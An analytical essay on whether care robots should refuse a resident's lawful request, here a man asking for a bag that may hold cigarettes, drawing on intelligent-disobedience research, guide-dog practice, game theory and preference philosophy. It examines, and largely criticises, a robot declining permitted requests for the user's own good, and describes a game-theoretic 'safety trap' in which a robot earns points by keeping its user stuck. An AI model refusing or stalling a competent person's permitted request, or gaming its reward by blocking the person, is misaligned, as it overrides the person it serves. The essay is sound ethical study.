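# Care robots and residents who choose risk: whose goals should the robot serve?

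## The resident who asks for his cigarettes

A care robot helps a person with daily life, at home or in a care home, by fetching, reminding, monitoring or talking. Designers usually assume that this person, the resident, wants to stay healthy and safe. That assumption rarely causes trouble when the robot reminds someone to drink water, but it does when a resident asks for something that is bad for him and the robot must either bring it or not.

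In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) worked through such a request for a competition in ethical robot design. They chose an adult who asks for his own bag. *Roboethics as a Design Challenge* (2022) describes an earlier competition of this kind, in which entrants programmed a simulated robot that delivers items around a family home, where an underage family member might ask it for an alcoholic drink.

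Mohammed lives in a care home for the elderly. He has respiratory problems and depression, and he misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to bring his bag from another room. The robot's list of ways to relax him consists of chewing gum, meditating and smoking. Because the bag may contain cigarettes, the robot instead offers him gum that is already in the room. When Mohammed insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants to smoke. It checks the request against its standing goal of protecting his physical and mental health, finds a conflict and declines.

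This is called intelligent disobedience, which means declining an order because carrying it out would defeat a standing goal, as a guide dog does at an unsafe crossing. Paster and colleagues break it into five steps. They note that either choice may harm Mohammed's health, since a cigarette may worsen his breathing and a refusal may worsen his depression. So they would have the robot soften its refusal and suggest meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse. They propose testing this in a simulation, and then in a video game where one person plays the resident and another plays the robot, but they report no results, so the case is not evidence of how a real resident would react to the refusal.

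Near the end, the paper acknowledges a weakness in its approach, which assumes "complete cooperation and value alignment" between robot and human. It assumes that Mohammed shares the goal of maintaining his health and safety, although he might prefer to smoke if he had full autonomy to choose. The paper also concedes that the robot may be wrong about the bag, which could hold a phone that he wants for entertainment. Looking inside the bag would correct that mistake, but the doubt about his goals would remain even if everyone knew that the bag held only cigarettes.

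### What care robots do in 2026

Stretch 4, a wheeled machine with a telescoping gripper, is probably the closest thing to Mohammed's robot that people live with today. The American company Hello Robot sells it for nearly $30,000. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes one that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting in a couple's apartment. The robot prompts Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has a traumatic brain injury and dementia, to eat lunch, drink water, take his medicine and wash. It also asks him whether he wants to exercise and, if he says yes, plays a workout video on its screen. The typical version can fetch a water bottle and hold it out while a person drinks through a straw. Marquis's wife can now leave him with the robot while she goes out for groceries.

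ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, is a talking device that looks like a desk lamp and sits on a table next to a touch screen, so it does not fetch things. It gives medication reminders and encourages people to drink enough, move about and keep good sleep routines, according to *Check your eligibility now*, ElliQ's page for applicants in Washington State. Pluribus News' *As America's population ages, states are looking to AI* reports that in March 2026 Washington became the first state to let Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, pay for ElliQ. Washington's ElliQ programme is for people living at home and excludes residents of assisted living. Participants in an earlier pilot in the state engaged with the device 60 times a day on average, according to a company figure in Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*.

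Respess, Blalock and Lobaton, in *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, want robots to help people with mild cognitive impairment with household chores, medication schedules and safety checks, and they think such robots will need guidance for when commands conflict. But developers at a robot fair in Beijing, interviewed for the Chinese news agency Xinhua by 潘 and 赵 (2026) in *机器人，离服务“一老一小”还有多远*, said today's robots cannot look after older people who are unable to care for themselves. They said the robots mostly give reminders, call for help after a fall, or let someone check on a person remotely. Some exhibitors showed more capable robots, including one that converts from a wheelchair into a helper that fetches objects and assists with feeding.

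None of these products does everything Mohammed's robot does, though most of the parts exist. A gripper that can carry a water bottle can also carry a packet of cigarettes, and ElliQ already runs on large language models that can hold a conversation about what a person wants.

Mohammed's robot refuses his request, whereas most disagreements with present robots arise when a person refuses something the robot proposes. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) considers a robot that reminds residents of their therapy sessions. Every group consulted agreed that the robot should ultimately accept a resident's refusal, but all except the residents wanted it to try some persuasion first. Caregivers also worried about the safety of residents who decide to go back to their rooms alone.

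### What it means to align a machine with one person

Value alignment is the match between what a machine pursues and what the people it serves want or have reason to want. Much of the difficulty about Mohammed is that what he wants may differ from what he has reason to want.

Roboticists have often worked with the first half only. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) ask that a robot's objectives match those of its human users. In their model, the human and the robot share a reward function, which is a numerical description of how good each outcome is. Only the human knows this function, and the robot has to infer it from what she does. In their example, she wants to make soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. They earn a reward only if they cook the dish she had in mind, so the robot has no reason to insist on salad, even if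 salad is healthier.

Paster and colleagues cite that paper for the term "value alignment", but in Mohammed's case the matching goes in the opposite direction. The designers give the robot health as a standing goal and then assume that he shares it. If he doesn't, a robot that keeps him from smoking matches its designers' objectives but not his. One could still call it aligned in the second sense by arguing that he has reason to want healthier lungs even if he doesn't want them.

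Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the technical problem of making a machine reliably pursue a given goal from the normative problem of choosing that goal. For one person with one machine, he asks whether the machine should do what the person intends or what is good for them, and he lists instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets. These targets soon diverge in the care home. Mohammed instructs the robot to fetch the bag. He may intend to smoke, or only to relax. A doctor would probably say it is in his interest to leave the cigarettes alone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds the question of whether only the user should count or other people too, which matters in a care home because other people are always nearby.

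*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that might fail to match: values, goals and preferences. Values are lasting and general, and they guide a person across many situations. Goals are concrete things the person pursues in one situation for the sake of those values. Preferences rank the options at hand. Mohammed prefers a cigarette to gum, and his goal is to relax this afternoon. The value behind that goal could be comfort, independence, or keeping up a habit of decades. An observer cannot always infer the value from the goal, as Hegemann and colleagues point out, so a robot could get the goal right and still misjudge what matters to him. They also cite a review of 94 papers on alignment, 79% of which neither defined nor described values.

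They also used a scenario very close to Mohammed's. They showed participants six human–AI interactions to develop a questionnaire on how well a machine seems to match its user's values. In one, a medical care robot enforces health goals that its purchaser set, against the will of the person it looks after.

Companies meet the same ambiguity when they define what their products are for. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026), two of whom work for the company that makes ElliQ, reproduce the robot's ethics code in full in *Building a companion*. One sentence in the code's introduction makes the users' benefit "always paramount" and has their wishes "guide all interactions and decision making". Both are possible for someone who would like to walk more, but the code gives no procedure for a user whose wishes and benefit conflict, except that his wishes should govern the robot's unprompted recommendations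 "when possible". In practice, ElliQ needs the user's agreement before it promotes a goal that a caregiver has suggested. This determines what the robot may urge him to do, but not how it should respond when he asks for something harmful.

### Four residents who could be asking

Paster and colleagues say that Mohammed misses smoking. They do not say whether he gave it up by choice or only because the home forbids it, or what he thinks of the habit now, so at least four kinds of resident could be making his request.

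(a) The settled smoker knows what smoking does to his lungs and, on reflection, wants to carry on. He may also care about his health, but less than he cares about smoking.

(b) The resident wants to stop smoking. He has told his daughter and the nurse that he is quitting, and he meant it, but this afternoon he wants a cigarette.

(c) The resident is undecided and would say so if anyone asked. Some days he says he ought to give up smoking, and on others that at his age it hardly matters.

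(d) The resident cannot make this decision at present because he lacks decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when it has to be made. The cause might be lasting, such as advanced dementia, or temporary, such as a fever.

Any of them might ask for the bag, turn down the gum and insist. The robot would correctly conclude each time that he wants to smoke, but that would not help tell them apart. They differ in how the wish for a cigarette fits with the rest of what they want, and the last also differs in whether he is able to decide.

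The assumption of a shared health goal is roughly true of the resident who wants to stop smoking. It is false of the settled smoker, or at best leaves out how he ranks health against other things, and it is not yet true or false of the undecided resident. What the resident who lacks capacity says today may not settle whether he shares the goal, and before he fell ill he could have held any of the other three positions. People also move between these positions. A settled smoker may decide to quit after a bad winter, and someone who was quitting may give up the attempt and feel relieved. Nothing in the case suggests that Mohammed lacks capacity. He has a diagnosis of depression, but that does not mean he is unable to make this particular decision.

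### Three kinds of reason for refusing

A robot might decline to bring the bag for Mohammed's own good, to protect other people, or because of the house rule. Paster and colleagues use all three reasons without distinguishing them. When their robot checks the request, it finds a conflict with Mohammed's own health. When they discuss what designers have to specify, the standing goal is the safety and health of people in the care centre generally. In the reply they then suggest, the robot tells him only that smoking is not allowed here.

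The reason based on his own good applies wherever he smokes, even alone in a field. It is the only one of the three reasons that raises the question of paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing a person's own decision for that person's good.

Harm to others depends much more on where and how the resident smokes. The state of his own lungs doesn't affect it. A neighbour may breathe the smoke, or a lit cigarette may fall on bedding in a building full of people who cannot get out quickly. If he smokes alone on a bench in the garden, most of this risk is gone.

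The house rule binds people because the home made it, whether they are healthy or sick. Paster and colleagues illustrate this, perhaps without meaning to, when they imagine a visitor making the same request. The robot refuses the visitor too, citing the rule and not anyone's respiratory problems. The home may have adopted the rule for the neighbours' sake, for the residents' health or to satisfy an insurer, and a robot can apply it without knowing which. The rule is also narrower than the refusal. As the case states it, the rule forbids smoking in the home, but not owning cigarettes or carrying a bag from one room to another.

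Suppose the robot cites the rule and Mohammed answers that he will smoke outside. That satisfies the rule and addresses most of the worry about other people, but it doesn't protect his lungs. If the robot still refuses, the rule was not its only reason. Paster and colleagues count transparency among the ethical demands on such a robot, and say it should tell the user why it is disobeying. By their own standard, the robot should have told Mohammed at the start that the harm to his lungs was one of its reasons.

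## The guide-dog model and its assumption of a shared goal

Paster and colleagues modelled their robot on guide dogs, so part of their case for refusing Mohammed depends on how closely his request resembles a blind person's command to step into traffic.

### How a guide dog disobeys

A guide dog and its handler divide the work of crossing a street. *Seeing Eye Dogs*, from the American guide-dog school The Seeing Eye, explains that the handler listens for traffic moving parallel to the crossing and then says "forward." The dog watches for cars that turn into the crossing or run a red light, and if one comes, it disobeys the command until the way is clear.

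In *Towards Robotic Companions*, Hwang, Jung and colleagues (2024) interviewed 23 handlers and five trainers to inform the design of robot guide dogs. They report that the handler generally decides where to go and the dog keeps the journey safe. Two handlers described dogs that headed for a familiar grocery store when the handler was going somewhere else. Both handlers said "No" and redirected the dog. A guide dog protects its handler from traffic on the way to a shop, but it doesn't stop the handler from buying cigarettes there.

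Handlers also help maintain the refusal. *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), from another school, Pilot Dogs, advises them to rehearse it, preferably once on every walk. The handler waits at a quiet side road until a car approaches, says "forward" just before it pulls in front of her, and praises the dog for staying put. If she habitually rushes the dog into the road, it learns that she wants instant obedience and may stop checking for cars. Since a handler has many chances to train the refusal away, maintaining it is good evidence that she wants it.

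A guide dog's refusal is often closer to a warning than to a veto. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* on street crossings advises that if the dog hesitates, the handler should assess the traffic again before repeating the command. One handler told Hwang and colleagues that dogs "can't communicate why, but they just stop." Handlers then feel for the hazard with a hand or foot. If they find nothing they may go on, and sometimes they have accidents such as tripping off a kerb or falling into a pool.

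Some guide dogs refuse to go down stairs until the handler shows that she knows about them. *handling steps*, a message to a mailing list for guide-dog users, describes a dog that stops at the top of a flight and ignores "forward" until its handler puts her left foot on the next step. The dog then takes her down, leaving the decision to her even though the stairs are as steep as before. *GDF's step refusal*, on the same list, calls this routine a form of intelligent disobedience but adds that many of the school's graduates drop or change it.

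### Mohammed's request in five steps

In *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) challenged researchers to build a robot that could replace or surpass a guide dog, and offered this robot as a model for care robots in general. In their scenario, a blind handler wants to cross a road and does not know that a car is approaching. She says "hop up", the usual command for a dog that has stalled, and the robot should refuse even if she insists. Mirsky and Stone want the robot to make the final decision in hazardous situations like this and to use a reasonable amount of force to stop her. Prospective users may not want to give up that much control, since participants in *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025) wanted comprehensive control over the robot.

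Mirsky and Stone divide intelligent disobedience into the five steps that Paster and colleagues later applied to Mohammed.

| Step | Robot guide at a crossing | Mohammed's robot |
|---|---|---|
| Global objectives: the robot's standing goals | Keep the handler safe | Protect his physical and mental health |
| Local objectives: what the person wants done now | Reach her destination | Help him relax |
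| Plan recognition: how the person means to do it | Cross here, now | Smoke a cigarette from the bag |
| Consistency check: whether the plan conflicts with the standing goals | It does, because a car is coming | It does, because smoking may worsen his breathing |
| Mediation: what to do about the conflict | Wait, or lead her to another crossing | Decline, and suggest gum, meditation or a nurse |

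Mohammed's view of smoking belongs at the first step, where someone chooses and ranks the robot's standing goals. He might say that an afternoon cigarette matters more to him than some further loss of breath, but the designers have made health a standing goal before he says anything. Paster and colleagues suggest that designers could specify such goals with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. It could in principle infer his ranking, but they do not use it for that in his case. The planning system in *R-HTN* (2026) also has built-in directives that outrank its user's commands. When a command would violate one, the system looks for another way to fulfil the user's intent.

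Mirsky and Stone raise the problem of value alignment only at the second step, where the robot works out what the handler wants now. That is reasonable at a crossing, since nobody doubts that she wants to stay alive. But Mohammed may disagree with the robot about the standing goals, which belong to the first step, so the framework doesn't address that disagreement. How the robot can help him also depends on how it describes his local objective. If the objective is to relax, the robot can refuse him a cigarette and still help by offering gum, but gum won't help if the objective is to smoke.

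At the third step, even if the robot guessed correctly about the bag, it would not learn what he thinks of smoking. At the fourth, it could weigh his view on one side of the conflict, but Paster and colleagues say that a plan cannot go ahead if it conflicts with a strict standing goal. At the fifth, the robot uses what it has stored about him, including his depression, to choose its words. He can accept or refuse the gum, but nothing he says sends the robot back to the first step to reconsider whether he shares its goal.

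*Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021), a companion paper, describes the seeing-eye robot as an extension of its handler's desires. It intends intelligent disobedience for cases where the refusal fits the human's own objectives. By that standard, a robot is not practising intelligent disobedience if it refuses, for the sake of his health, a resident who has made a settled choice to smoke. The refusal might still be right, but it would need another justification.

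### What the handler lacks and the smoker knows

A handler who steps towards an unseen car does not know it is there. If someone told her, she would stop, and she would thank the dog afterwards. A smoker usually knows the risk. Given the state of Mohammed's lungs, someone has probably already warned him. Telling him again would not make him withdraw the request, and he might not be grateful for the refusal.

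The cases also differ in timing. A car can kill the handler within seconds, so the dog has to act at once. One more cigarette after decades of smoking adds only a little to damage that builds up slowly, so the robot has time to discuss it with Mohammed. The dog's refusal also only delays the handler, who crosses when the car has gone, whereas the robot's objection to cigarettes is permanent, so Mohammed would never get one.

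The analogy works well for some requests. Suppose a nurse has just started an oxygen supply beside his chair and he hasn't noticed. The robot then has information about a danger that he lacks, much as the dog does. But the robot can tell him about the oxygen, and he will probably put the cigarettes away himself. A dog has to stop its handler partly because it can't tell her what it has seen, so a robot that can talk has much less need to stop him.

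The argument from guide dog to care robot can be set out as follows.

1. The handler would rather avoid the car than cross now.
2. She gives the command only because she does not know about the car.
3. When a person's order goes against what matters most to them, and they give it only for lack of a fact, refusing serves them better than obeying.
4. The resident would rather protect his health than smoke this cigarette.
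5. He asks for it only because he does not know what it may do to him, or cannot take it in.
6. So refusing serves him better than fetching the cigarettes.

The premises about the handler seem right, and premise 3 is plausible when there is no time to supply the missing fact, but premises 4 and 5 are problematic.

Both are false of the settled smoker. He understands the risk and ranks the cigarette higher.

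Premise 4 is true of the resident who wants to stop, at least going by what he told his daughter and the nurse. Premise 5 is false of him, because he knows why he was quitting. We could rewrite premise 5 to cover cravings as well as ignorance, and that might give us a good argument for refusing him. But the guide-dog model wouldn't support that argument, because trainers don't teach dogs to hold their handlers to resolutions.

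Premise 5 also fails for the undecided resident, who knows the risk. Premise 4 is neither true nor false of him until he decides, so a robot that treats it as true makes the decision for him.

The resident who lacks capacity is most like the handler, because he may be unable to recognise the danger. In his case the doubtful premise is premise 4, since the robot may not know what he cared about before he fell ill. Even so, he is not much like the handler, who would understand at once if somebody told her about the car.

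Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, also distinguish between the two kinds of refusal. They label the guide dog's refusal "safety" and a robot's refusal to bring an alcoholic homeowner a beer "clash of autonomy". In their view, a user should be able to override a refusal that protects only the user, but not one that protects bystanders, who cannot consent to the risk in the same way.

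But Slavkovik and colleagues also list the guide dog among the cases where the human should have no override, because obeying would lead to direct serious harm. This is hard to reconcile with letting users override refusals made for their own safety. The guide dog may be an exception because the handler doesn't know about the risk and so cannot accept it, although the paper does not say this. If so, Mohammed could overrule the robot as long as his smoking endangered nobody else, he had the authority to do so, and he accepted liability for the result. The robot would first have to justify its refusal.

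### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog and its handler as players in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before responding. The handler is the leader and proposes an action. The follower is the dog, or a robot in its place, which can obey or disobey. If it obeys, the action goes ahead and the situation changes. Otherwise, everything stays as it was and the handler proposes again. The game ends when the handler reaches the goal or comes to harm.

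Hornig and Mirsky sort the leader's possible actions in any situation into three sets: those that lead to the goal, those that are harmful, and those that are neither. The leader can tell which actions lead to the goal, but not which of the remaining actions are harmful. The follower can distinguish all three sets. The table below lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second, using the rewards that Hornig and Mirsky give for training learning agents.

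| The leader proposes | The follower obeys | The follower disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| An action that reaches the goal | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| A harmful action | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Any other action | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |

In a one-step game, the follower does best by blocking harmful actions and obeying everything else. The leader, expecting this, proposes an action that reaches the goal if there is one. If there isn't, the leader gets 0 whatever happens. Hornig and Mirsky extend the result to longer games by working backwards from the end, and conclude that if the goal is reachable, optimal play reaches it in finite time. The follower gets no reward when the leader reaches the goal. Hornig and Mirsky consider this an advantage because a designer can build the safety behaviour without specifying the goal to the machine.

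If Mohammed's goal is to smoke, fetching his cigarettes leads to the goal but is also medically harmful. The scheme's three sets of actions do not overlap, so this action has to go into one of them, and the choice decides whether the robot obeys. Hornig and Mirsky also assume that the leader always recognises an action that reaches the goal and never recognises a harmful one. Their game therefore cannot represent someone who knowingly wants something harmful, such as a smoker who understands the risk.

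Their definition resolves the case of the settled smoker, though perhaps not as a designer of care robots would like. It counts an action as harmful when the leader's own utility from it is below zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smoker values this afternoon's cigarette at 3 and counts its effect on his lungs as −1. His total is 2, so the cigarette is not harmful in the game's sense. The robot must therefore obey, and it loses a point every time it refuses. A designer who classifies the cigarette as harmful anyway is using a doctor's utility instead of the smoker's.

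The same sum gives no stable answer for the resident who wants to stop smoking. When he spoke to the nurse, he might have rated breaking his resolution at −4, which makes the total −2, so the robot should refuse. This afternoon he may rate it at only −1, which makes the total 1, so the robot should fetch the cigarettes. The undecided resident has no settled numbers, and someone else may have to estimate them for the resident who lacks capacity. Hornig and Mirsky avoid these difficulties by assuming that the follower knows from the start which actions are harmful. That assumption is fair for a guide dog that can see a car, but working out which actions are harmful is most of the problem for Mohammed's robot.

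A longer game can also go wrong through what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads only to another situation in the set. The leader can never succeed there, but the follower earns a point each time it blocks a harmful proposal. Because the game does not discount later rewards, those points can add up without limit, which gives the follower a reason to steer the leader into a trap. While an action that reaches the goal is still available, the leader can prevent this by proposing it repeatedly until the follower, which loses a point each time it refuses that action, gives in.

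A robot that offers Mohammed gum forever looks a lot like a safety trap. If he wants a cigarette and the designer has classed cigarettes as harmful, nothing the robot will do, including offering gum or meditation, reaches his goal. Each time he asks for the bag, the robot refuses and gains a point. If he only wants to relax and gum relaxes him, the gum reaches his goal and there is no trap. If, by his own utility, cigarettes count as reaching the goal, each refusal is an error, and he should eventually get the bag by insisting.

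In Paster and colleagues' case his insistence has the opposite effect, because it is what convinces the robot to refuse.

A designer could remove the incentive by giving the follower no points for refusing and keeping only the penalty for letting harm happen. The follower would still block harmful actions but would no longer gain from keeping the leader in a trap. Mohammed would still be trapped, though, unless he found a nurse or fetched the bag himself, and the leader in the game has no such options.

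### Why researchers assume full alignment

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, grades disobedience by how much autonomy the machine has. At level 0 it has none and can only appear to disobey, as when a factory arm stops because of a faulty motor. A level 1 machine supports what a person is doing, like a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. A level 2 machine can ignore a person's input, like a robotic vacuum that refuses to keep cleaning because a small animal is in its path. Mirsky also assigns level 2 to the guide dog that refuses to cross. When the dog pulls its handler away from an obstacle, it briefly takes control, which is level 3. A level 4 machine breaks the constraints it works under, for instance by leaving its fenced warehouse to carry explosives away from a fire. A level 5 machine rejects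 its whole mission.

Mohammed's robot would be at level 2, like the dog at the kerb. The scale measures how much control the machine takes from the person, so a refusal can rank low whether or not the machine and the person share a goal.

Mirsky deals with that question by proposing that researchers start by assuming that the machine has a persistent mission and that its objectives fully align with those of its human teammates, mainly because weighing individual objectives against shared ones "adds significant complexity". Mirsky would therefore study disobedience first in fully cooperative settings, such as guide robots, and only later in harder ones, such as law enforcement. Mirsky expects that researchers might be able to drop the assumption in future.

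Assuming a shared goal seems a sensible way to start a research programme. Recognising a car, working out which crossing the handler means to use and stopping her without knocking her over are already hard without a dispute over goals. If everyone agrees on the goal, a researcher can also tell whether a refusal was a mistake by checking whether the handler was in danger. With the settled smoker, two researchers could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the robot should have refused.

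A robot built on this assumption cannot recognise that a resident wants something different. When he asks for something that conflicts with the standing goal, it can conclude only that he is missing a fact or has chosen a bad plan. Yet residents who have decided to keep smoking, or who are undecided, would not be unusual in a care home. Mirsky also wants ultimate control to stay with the robot's human designers, who are not the residents making the requests.

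Mirsky explains that existing machines take over from people mainly in navigation because vehicles have clear goals, well-defined rules and good sensor data. Surgery, education and mental health involve complicated human intentions and slow or sparse feedback, and Mirsky thinks the social and ethical considerations in these fields encourage designs that "err on the side of compliance". A depressed man's request for his bag seems much closer to mental health than to navigation, which would be a reason for the robot to bring it.

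## Stated, revealed and endorsed preferences in people who smoke

Premise 4 of the guide-dog argument was that the resident would rather protect his health than smoke this cigarette. "Would rather" could refer to what he says he prefers, what he does when he has the choice, or what he wants when he thinks it over. These often differ in people who smoke, so the premise can be true in one sense and false in another.

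### Kinds of preference

A stated preference is what a person says they want. Mohammed states one when he asks for his bag, and he would have stated a conflicting one if he had told a nurse last week that he was done with cigarettes. A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want. If gum and cigarettes are both within his reach and he takes a cigarette, he reveals a preference for it, whatever he has said. An endorsed preference is one that the person, on reflection, wants to have and to act on. Someone who craves a cigarette and smokes it, but wishes he did not want it, has a preference that he does not endorse.

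Gabriel's list of targets for alignment counts revealed and informed preferences separately, which makes six in all. The last column applies them to Mohammed.

| Target | What the machine does | What this might mean for Mohammed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he tells it to do | Bring the bag, even if he named the wrong one |
| Expressed intentions | What he means it to do | Bring whatever he wanted from the bag |
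| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour suggests he prefers | Bring cigarettes, if he usually picks them over gum |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | Bring cigarettes if he would still want them with the facts about his lungs in mind |
| Interest or well-being | What is best for him, objectively speaking | Probably leave the cigarettes where they are |
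| Values | What it morally ought to do, as he or society defines that | Depends on how he or society ranks freedom, health and the neighbours' air |

Endorsed preferences are not on this list, and they differ from the nearest item, informed preferences. A person's informed preferences are those he would have if his facts and reasoning were corrected. But a smoker can know everything about tobacco, reason perfectly well and still have a craving he wishes he could lose. Another may wholeheartedly endorse his smoking because he believes it loosens his cough. Gabriel adds, following Hume, that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any goal, including harming oneself. The settled smoker's preference may therefore be informed as well as endorsed.

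None of these preferences is the same as welfare, which is how well a person's life goes for him. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines the views of the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defines a preference as a ranking that takes in everything the person thinks relevant, which can include other people. A resident may give a friend his garden-facing room because, all things considered, he prefers her to have it, and he may be worse off as a result. Hausman concludes that welfare does not consist in satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones. He thinks preferences are usually good evidence about welfare, because people usually choose with their own good in mind and know something about it.

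### What a choice does not show

The idea of revealed preference comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who wanted a theory of demand that did not depend on people's feelings. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), he worked only from what people buy. If a person picks x when she could have had y, she reveals a preference for x over y. To be consistent, she must never pick y when x is available.

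Inferring preferences from behaviour suits a robot, which can watch a resident all day but cannot observe his thoughts. Gabriel considers it an advantage that the machine has data on behaviour. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) classes inverse reinforcement learning, the method that Paster and colleagues suggested, as aiming at revealed preferences. It classes methods that try to correct for a person's cognitive biases as aiming at informed preferences.

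Amartya Sen objected, in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), that a choice alone does not show the reason for it. Suppose Mohammed takes gum while the nurse is in the room and a cigarette when she has left. By Samuelson's rule he has contradicted himself, since both were available each time. He may still be consistent, though, if he prefers cigarettes to gum but hates to be seen smoking. An observer could keep the rule by treating "a cigarette in front of the nurse" as a separate option, but would have to know Mohammed's reason to know that this was the right way to divide the options. Sen thought economists exaggerated the difficulty of asking people what they want and underestimated the difficulty of working it out from what they do.

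Gabriel describes a related problem for machines. Many different reward functions fit any given piece of behaviour, so the machine has to assume something about how rational the person is before it can choose between them. Behaviour also reveals preferences only about choices people actually face. A resident who goes a month without a cigarette in a home that forbids smoking has revealed very little about whether he wants to smoke, because smoking was not an option.

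Even a correct inference about what a resident prefers may not settle what a robot should do. Gabriel lists several reasons why people prefer things that harm them: they may not know about the harm, they may be addicted, they may discount the future steeply, or they may want to hurt themselves. Any of these could explain Mohammed's request, and a decent carer would respond differently to each. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Sen argued that people can come to want little because they have never had much. A resident who has stopped asking for cigarettes may have lost interest in them, or he may have learned that asking is useless. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* finds that developers still rely heavily on giving users what their choices or clicks suggest they want, despite these problems.

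### The willing and the unwilling addict

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the best-known account of what it is to endorse a desire. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire. People also have second-order desires, which are desires about their desires, such as wanting not to crave cigarettes. A person who wants a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves him to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

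Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain. He wants the desire to abstain to win, but it usually loses. Rostbøll points out that this man does want the drug, since otherwise he would not be an addict, but we can say that he does not want to want it. Frankfurt says, in a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, that such a person can meaningfully claim that what moves him to take the drug is "a force other than his own."

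The willing addict is just as addicted but is glad of it. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, another set of course notes, explains that if his desire to abstain ever took over, he would do whatever was necessary to restore his desire for the drug. Frankfurt's third figure, the wanton, has conflicting desires too but doesn't care which one he acts on.

The resident who wants to stop smoking is an unwilling addict, at least this afternoon. The settled smoker looks like a willing addict, though the match is not always exact. A willing addict would refuse a pill that painlessly removed the craving for good. I suspect that many settled smokers of eighty would take it, although they would not consider going through weeks of withdrawal for the same result. Such a man does not want to have the craving but, given that he has it, he endorses smoking today.

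The undecided resident cares which desire he acts on but has not yet made up his mind, so he is not a wanton. As for the resident who lacks capacity, someone who knew him before might remember which desire he wanted to act on.

Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), asked why a second-order desire should have any special authority, since it is still only a desire. If having a wish to smoke is not enough to show what the resident really wants, it is unclear why having a wish to be rid of that wish should be. A third-order desire to back it up would raise the same question. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress, and replied that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one of his desires. Watson thought this was arbitrary, and preferred to ask what the person values, meaning what he judges to be worth doing. The two tests would give the same answer for many residents, but not for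 someone who feels he ought to want to quit because everyone tells him so, yet privately thinks smoking with his friends in the garden is one of the better things left in his life.

That resident also illustrates another objection, that habit or pressure can produce an endorsement. His daughter may have asked him so often whether he has stopped that he now tells himself he wants to. Conversely, after six failed attempts to quit, a man may decide that he never really wanted to, since this is easier to live with than wanting it and failing. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposed looking at how a person came to have a desire and asking whether he would have resisted that process if he had paid attention to it. A friend could sensibly ask him this, but a robot that has known him for a few months has little chance of answering it.

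I still think Frankfurt's distinction is useful here, mainly because it describes something the resident can often report himself. If he says "I want one, but I wish I didn't," a carer learns something she couldn't learn from his request or his smoking. But his saying so isn't decisive evidence about what he wants most.

### What smokers say and what they do

If nearly all older smokers wanted to stop, a robot could assume they shared this health goal and usually be right. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues analysed the 2022 round of a national household survey of 27,651 American adults. They counted people as having recently quit successfully if they had stopped smoking for at least six months within the past year.

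| | All adults | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to quit | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| Tried in the past year | 53.3% | 48.6% |
| Recently succeeded | 8.8% | 5.6% |

About four in ten older smokers did not say that they wanted to quit. A robot that assumed every older smoker wants to quit would be wrong often enough to matter. The survey leaves out people who live in institutions, so the share in care homes could be higher or lower. VanFrank and colleagues also warn that respondents may give the answers they think they should. If some older smokers said they wanted to quit only for that reason, settled smokers are more common than the table shows.

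More recent figures are similar. According to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Prevention & Early Detection Facts & Figures 2026* (2026), 55% of American smokers tried to quit in 2024 and about 11% succeeded for six months or more. Smokers aged 18 to 24 were more likely than older adults to try and to succeed. However, 82% of people aged 65 and over who had ever smoked had given up by then, compared with 65% of adults of all ages. This difference is partly because people who keep smoking die earlier, but it also means that those who still smoke in old age are an unusual group, made up of people who never wanted to stop and people who have had decades to try and fail.

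Xinhua's *Smoking rate in Britain falls to record low* (2026) reports from official statistics that 9.8% of adults in Britain smoked in 2025. A year earlier, Scottish Grocer (2025) reported that 56% of smokers in an official survey intended to give up, 24% of them within three months. The article opens by describing the 56% as "projected to quit", which treats a stated preference as a forecast. Drink and Drugs News' *More than a million people quit smoking last year* (2026) reports that 35% of British smokers tried to stop in 2025.

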